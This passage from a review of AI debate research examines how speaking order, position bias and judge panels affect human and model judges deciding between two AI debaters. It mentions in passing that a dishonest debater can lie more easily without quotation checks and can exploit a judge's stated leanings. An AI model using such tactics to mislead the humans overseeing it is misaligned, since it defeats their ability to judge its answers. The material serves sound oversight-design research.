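The models did better on the two debates where the culprit's accusers spoke second, and five of the six were right about the trophy, which suggests that the accusers' case in those debates was not weak. The models chose the first side in only 9 of their 24 verdicts, or 38%, compared with 71% for people reading the same words. With so few verdicts, the models' preference for the second side could easily be chance. But people's preference for the first side seems to come more from how they read a debate than from weak speeches.

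### Speakers who can change their minds

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found in *When Order Matters* that first speakers also have more influence when AI models cooperate. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The members spoke one after another for four rounds about a multiple-choice question, and the group's answer was the majority of their final answers. The researchers tested ten combinations of weaker and stronger models on 798 questions.

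To measure the stronger model's influence, the researchers first asked each model to answer alone. They then counted how often the group ended up with the stronger model's answer on questions where it had disagreed with the weaker ones. When the stronger model spoke after the two weaker ones, it had much less influence and the groups were less accurate. Instructing it to be less agreeable helped restore its influence.

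AI researchers often call this method debate too, but it has no judge and nobody has to defend a particular side. The first speaker gains by persuading the other speakers. The first speaker in an adversarial debate cannot win over an opponent this way, at least if the debaters follow instructions like those of Carro and colleagues, which forbid them to concede. The cooperating models are more like jurors voting one after another, where a juror who hears three guilty votes may switch and vote guilty too.

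When the stronger model moved to the end, it also had to answer two copies of the same model, the second of which had already responded to the first. The stronger model may have lost influence because it faced an established majority rather than because it spoke late.

### Why the judges might have leaned in opposite directions

The experiments on AI and human judges differed in nearly every respect:

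| | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One AI model | 369 people |
| Question | A moral or political issue | Which of two suspects did it |
| What the judge could bring | Its own opinion on the issue | No knowledge of the case |
| Extra reply for the second side | Yes | No |
| Side the judge favoured | Second | First |

The extra reply is the most obvious reason for an advantage in the AI experiment, and Insko's mock jurors could also favour a second side that answered the first. Liu and colleagues' speeches were planned so that each rebuttal answered the other side's accusation but not its rebuttal, so the second side had nothing extra to answer, though the judge still read its rebuttal last. This could explain why the second side did not gain among human judges, but not why the first side did.

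The first side's gain resembles what happens when jurors adopt the first full account they hear. Its opening speech told people who knew nothing about the case what had happened, in chronological order, using facts that suited its accusation. Kerstholt and Jackson found a primacy effect under similar conditions, and the belief-adjustment model predicts one for short, simple cases that people judge once at the end.

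The human judges may have favoured the first side because their attention faded. They were online workers paid a flat fee of $4.50, and the website required them to spend only about 61 to 83 seconds on a whole debate before giving a verdict. Anyone who read the opening carefully and skimmed the rest would favour the first side without having built a story. The study cannot show whether fading attention or an early story caused the preference.

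Forgetting is an unlikely cause of the AI judge's preference, since the judge had the whole transcript when it decided. Some models may still give more weight to what comes later in a text. Xu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others in which AI models read opinions that other models had written independently, and the later opinions had more influence on the final answer. Since the opinions did not reply to one another, this was a recency effect and not the advantage of a reply. The six models that leaned slightly towards the second side in the detective debates are consistent with a recency effect, but they are too few to be strong evidence for it.

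The judge's prior beliefs may matter as much as either effect. In the constraint-satisfaction account, order has more influence on jurors who have not yet settled on a view. The AI judge usually reached the same verdict on a moral question whichever debater argued for it, so it seems to have held an opinion before reading the debate. People who knew nothing about a stolen trophy had no prior opinion and could form one from the first speech.

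The AI judge in this experiment was a small model, now well behind the strongest ones, and stronger models might not share its preference. The detective debates give some reason to expect that people and models judge even identical texts differently. If they do, a speaking order chosen from experiments with AI judges could mislead human judges.

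## Choosing and testing a turn order for AI debate

Human and AI judges leaned towards different speakers in the experiments so far, so the designer of an AI debate should test each choice of turn order on the kind of judge who will decide the debates. Jury research helps show which choices are worth testing.

### Writing in turn or at the same time

Insko's mock jurors favoured a second side that answered the first side's evidence. This advantage comes from knowing the other side's case when choosing an argument, so it should carry over to any debate judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The recency effect is less certain to carry over to a model judge, which does not forget the early rounds.

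Sequential turns make sense when each move has to answer the last one, as when two debaters narrow a dispute over a false count of primes to a single number. In a debate of a few short rounds, simultaneous turns lose little and remove one side's extra reply. Carro, Mester and colleagues chose simultaneous rounds for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) because their 2025 experiment had suggested that judges favour the second speaker. That experiment only weakly supports the choice, because the debater who spoke first had also picked the sides. A better reason to use simultaneous rounds is that they allow a clean test of the judge.

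### The position swap

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommend swapping the order of the debaters whenever a language model is the judge, so that it reads the same arguments in both orders. In their experiments, two copies of a model that had read a science-fiction story debated a question about it for three rounds, writing simultaneously in each, and a judge who had not read the story picked an answer. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate.

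Swapping the answers had the largest effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model judge. It had little effect on Khan and colleagues' human judges, but Liu and colleagues' human judges strongly favoured the first side. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their answers best, so those judges probably read more carefully than online workers who could finish a debate in about a minute.

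Swapping the order of the debaters' texts works cleanly only for simultaneous rounds, where either text can come first because both respond only to earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, if Bob's text were moved above Alice's, the judge would read his rebuttal before the claim it answers. The swap also can't change the fact that Bob read Alice's last argument before writing his own.

The designer of a sequential debate can instead run a new debate in which Bob opens. The arguments will differ too, but comparing many such pairs of debates can show how much speaking second helps or hurts on average, as long as each debater defends the same answer in both. This is closer to Kovařík and Carey's order-reversal test, which checks the debate as well as the judge.

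Even with simultaneous rounds, the swap usually changes both the order of the two sides and their labels. In Khan and colleagues' transcripts, the side that moves to the top also becomes "Debater A". A model may prefer the letter A, and one model they tried, GPT-4-Base, always chose it. To separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the top position, a designer could also swap the letters without moving the text.

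### What randomising the order repairs

Suppose a judge who ignored position would choose the true side with odds of about 1.5 to 1, and the favoured place multiplies a side's odds by about 1.65. In *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, the true side starts at about 0.4, and the favoured place adds about 0.5 to whichever side has it. When the true side has it, its log-odds are 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the judge chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or about 71%. When the false side has it, the true side's log-odds are 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the probability is about 48%.

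| Procedure | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|
| One reading, true side in the favoured place | 71% |
| One reading, false side in the favoured place | 48% |
| One reading, order chosen at random | 59% |
| Two readings in opposite orders, with a coin toss if the verdicts differ | 59% |
| Two readings in opposite orders, averaging the log-odds | 60% to 63% |
| One reading by a judge who ignores position | 60% |

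Randomising the order gives both sides the same chance of the favoured place, which removes the unfairness between them but doesn't make the judge more accurate. The bias still lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point here, and a larger bias would lower it more. If the favoured place were worth 2 in log-odds instead of 0.5, the judge would be right only 54% of the time, even with a random order.

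If the judge reads the debate in both orders and a coin toss decides when the verdicts differ, accuracy is the same as for one reading in a random order. Averaging the log-odds from the two readings does better because it cancels the position effect. If the judge misreads the arguments in the same way both times, that is the only gain, and accuracy rises to 60%. If the errors in each reading are independent, they partly cancel too, and accuracy rises to 63%. Most of the gain in this second case comes from reading twice, since two readings in the same randomly chosen order would give 62%.

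Comparing the verdicts from two readings also shows which ones to distrust. If the judge's errors are independent, the two verdicts in the example agree in about half the debates, and the judge is right in 69% of those. After a single reading, a judge can be confident in an unreliable verdict. Khan and colleagues report that in 25% of cases GPT-4-Turbo stayed more than 98% confident even when swapping the answers reversed its decision.

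Kenton and colleagues recommend randomising the position of the answers instead of judging every debate in both orders, which doubles the amount of judging and only slightly reduced the variation in their results. They also learned from Khan's team that its single-order runs always put the correct answer first. Such runs overstate the accuracy of a judge that leans towards the first answer, so the order must at least be random.

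A designer can test a judge for position bias with only 100 debates, by showing it each debate in both orders and counting how often it picks the debater in each position both times. In the example with independent errors, the judge would pick the favoured position both times in about 37 debates and the other position both times in about 14. An unbiased judge would produce a gap that large in only about one in 500 tests.

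### Correcting a biased model judge

Recent work on model judges mostly concerns comparisons between two texts, such as summaries, but the same methods could be tried on debates. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a position term for each judge from pairs shown in both orders. Zero means no preference, and negative numbers favour the later text. The terms were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In 908 comparisons, Claude-Haiku-4.5 did not choose the same summary in both orders. It chose the later one both times in 794 of these and the earlier one both times in one. The AI judge that favoured the second debater in 2025 was an older model from the same family, so a preference for later text might have contributed to that result.

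*DIAL* (2026) treats display order as a term in a Bradley-Terry model, which works like the example above. Each text has a quality, the difference in quality sets the log-odds of winning, and order adds a fixed amount. A designer who has estimated that amount can subtract it from a single reading. This saves the second reading but assumes that the bias is the same size in every debate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias varies with the task and is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

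Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that running more comparisons cannot remove a systematic bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that the bias is hard to remove afterwards because the comparisons alone don't show whether a judge prefers a text for its quality or its presentation. Telling these apart requires either a few trusted labels or comparisons designed to separate them. Position bias is easier to deal with than length bias, because the designer can swap the positions, whereas a longer argument may really be better.

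Developers can also train the judge. The survey describes a method that rewards a judge for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. The reward for correctness is essential because a judge could give the same verdict in both orders by always choosing the longer argument.

Asking the judge to score each debater instead of picking a winner may not avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six model judges that scored a single text by choosing from a list of possible scores, and found that a score's position in the list affected the choice.

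### Who opens and who closes

Unlike a criminal trial, an AI debate usually has no side with the burden of proof, so a coin toss can decide who opens. The toss must be independent of which answer is correct and of who chose the sides. This matters in what Kenton and colleagues call *open debate*, where one debater picks the answer it prefers and the other defends the alternative. On questions without a source text, the debater who picked chose the correct answer 84% of the time. If that debater always opened, as a plaintiff does, a judge who learned to side with the opener could be right equally often without reading the arguments. But the judge would then be wrong whenever that debater picked the wrong answer, which is when people most need the judge.

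A sequential debate could give the first speaker an extra reply, like the prosecution's rebuttal in American federal courts. This moves the unanswered turn from the second speaker to the first but doesn't remove it.

Model judges tend to favour longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, those who wrote more generally won more often with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. If the first speaker gets an extra reply, both debaters should therefore have the same total number of words.

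A ban on new claims in the last round would reduce the incentive to save a strong or exaggerated argument until nobody can answer it. Jury research offers little evidence on how much a final speaker gains by doing this, so the case for a ban rests on reasoning about debaters' incentives. A strict ban could hurt the honest side, because a good rebuttal often needs a new fact. When human judges chose the wrong answer in Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen quotations badly in 67% of cases. Some of those debaters had repeated old quotations instead of presenting new evidence, which a ban would have forced them to do in the last round.

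A better rule might allow new evidence in the last round only when it answers a claim the opponent has already made. Someone would have to judge what counts as an answer, though. Khan and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, a program that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. Judges were less accurate when debaters could make arguments without quotations, because the dishonest side could then lie more easily. The program works as well in the last round as in the first, but it does not detect when a debater misreads a genuine quotation.

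### Asking the judge for a view between rounds

Mock jurors who judged the evidence item by item often gave more weight to whatever came last. This finding may transfer to human debate judges, who also combine arguments as they read. A model judge rereads its earlier verdicts before deciding, so they could either anchor its final verdict or prompt it to correct for them. Designers would have to test which happens.

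Khan and colleagues let some judges make a statement after each round, which both debaters could see, and found no significant difference in human judges' accuracy. But the statements were meant for questions and requests for clarification, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of asking for a verdict. Judges who state a leaning also show the debaters which arguments are working, and a dishonest debater can use that information too.

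A designer can track a model judge's opinion during a debate by asking a separate copy for a verdict after each round and never showing the answer to the judge who decides. Jurors and other human judges can't be copied, so the nearest equivalent is to ask a random half of them for a verdict after each round, then compare their final verdicts with those of the rest to see whether asking made a difference.

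### One judge or several

A majority vote can magnify an order effect among debate judges, as it can on a jury. Suppose five independent judges like the one in the example vote on a debate. The majority is right 85% of the time if they all read it with the true side in the favoured place, but only 45% of the time if the false side is there. That gap of 40 points compares with 24 for a single judge. Unlike jurors, though, debate judges can read the same arguments in different orders. If each judge's order is random, the majority is right 67% of the time whichever side is true.

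In Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, taking the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo reduced its errors by 19%, and three votes were enough. Pooling four to eight human judgments on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

Carro and colleagues tested panels directly in 2026, in five experiments with people that produced 507 decisions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of true and false statements about science and technology, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They made a second version of every debate with the arguments swapped. Each person read only one debate, so the swap could balance the order across people but not average two readings by the same person.

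Single judges in the main experiment improved from 41% correct before the debate to 58% after it. To test voting, Carro and colleagues grouped existing judgments into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. These panels were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence, a difference of two panels. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied the votes were right 54% to 63% of the time, so voting may have helped a little, but 72 panels are too few to be sure.

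Discussion helped less. When small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Three people who have just read the same 600-word debate have much less to tell one another than twelve people who have sat through a week of testimony, so this is weak evidence against deliberation in long debates.

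Panels of copies of one model had a worse problem. Carro and colleagues instructed each copy to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic, then let the copies discuss the debate. In panels of three, a lone judge with the false belief switched to the majority's side 18% of the time, compared with 26% for a lone judge with the true belief. In panels of seven, the figures for judges in the minority were 9% and 17%. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%. An early vote can push human jurors towards the majority in a similar way, although Carro and colleagues had also instructed these models to hold their beliefs.

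The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models and gave them different personas. In panels of seven, 28% of judges with a false minority view gave way, compared with 11% of those with a true one, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The experiment changed the models and personas together, so we can't tell which helped. Until someone tests them separately, designers using model judges have better evidence for collecting votes independently, in randomly assigned orders, than for letting copies of one model talk until they agree.
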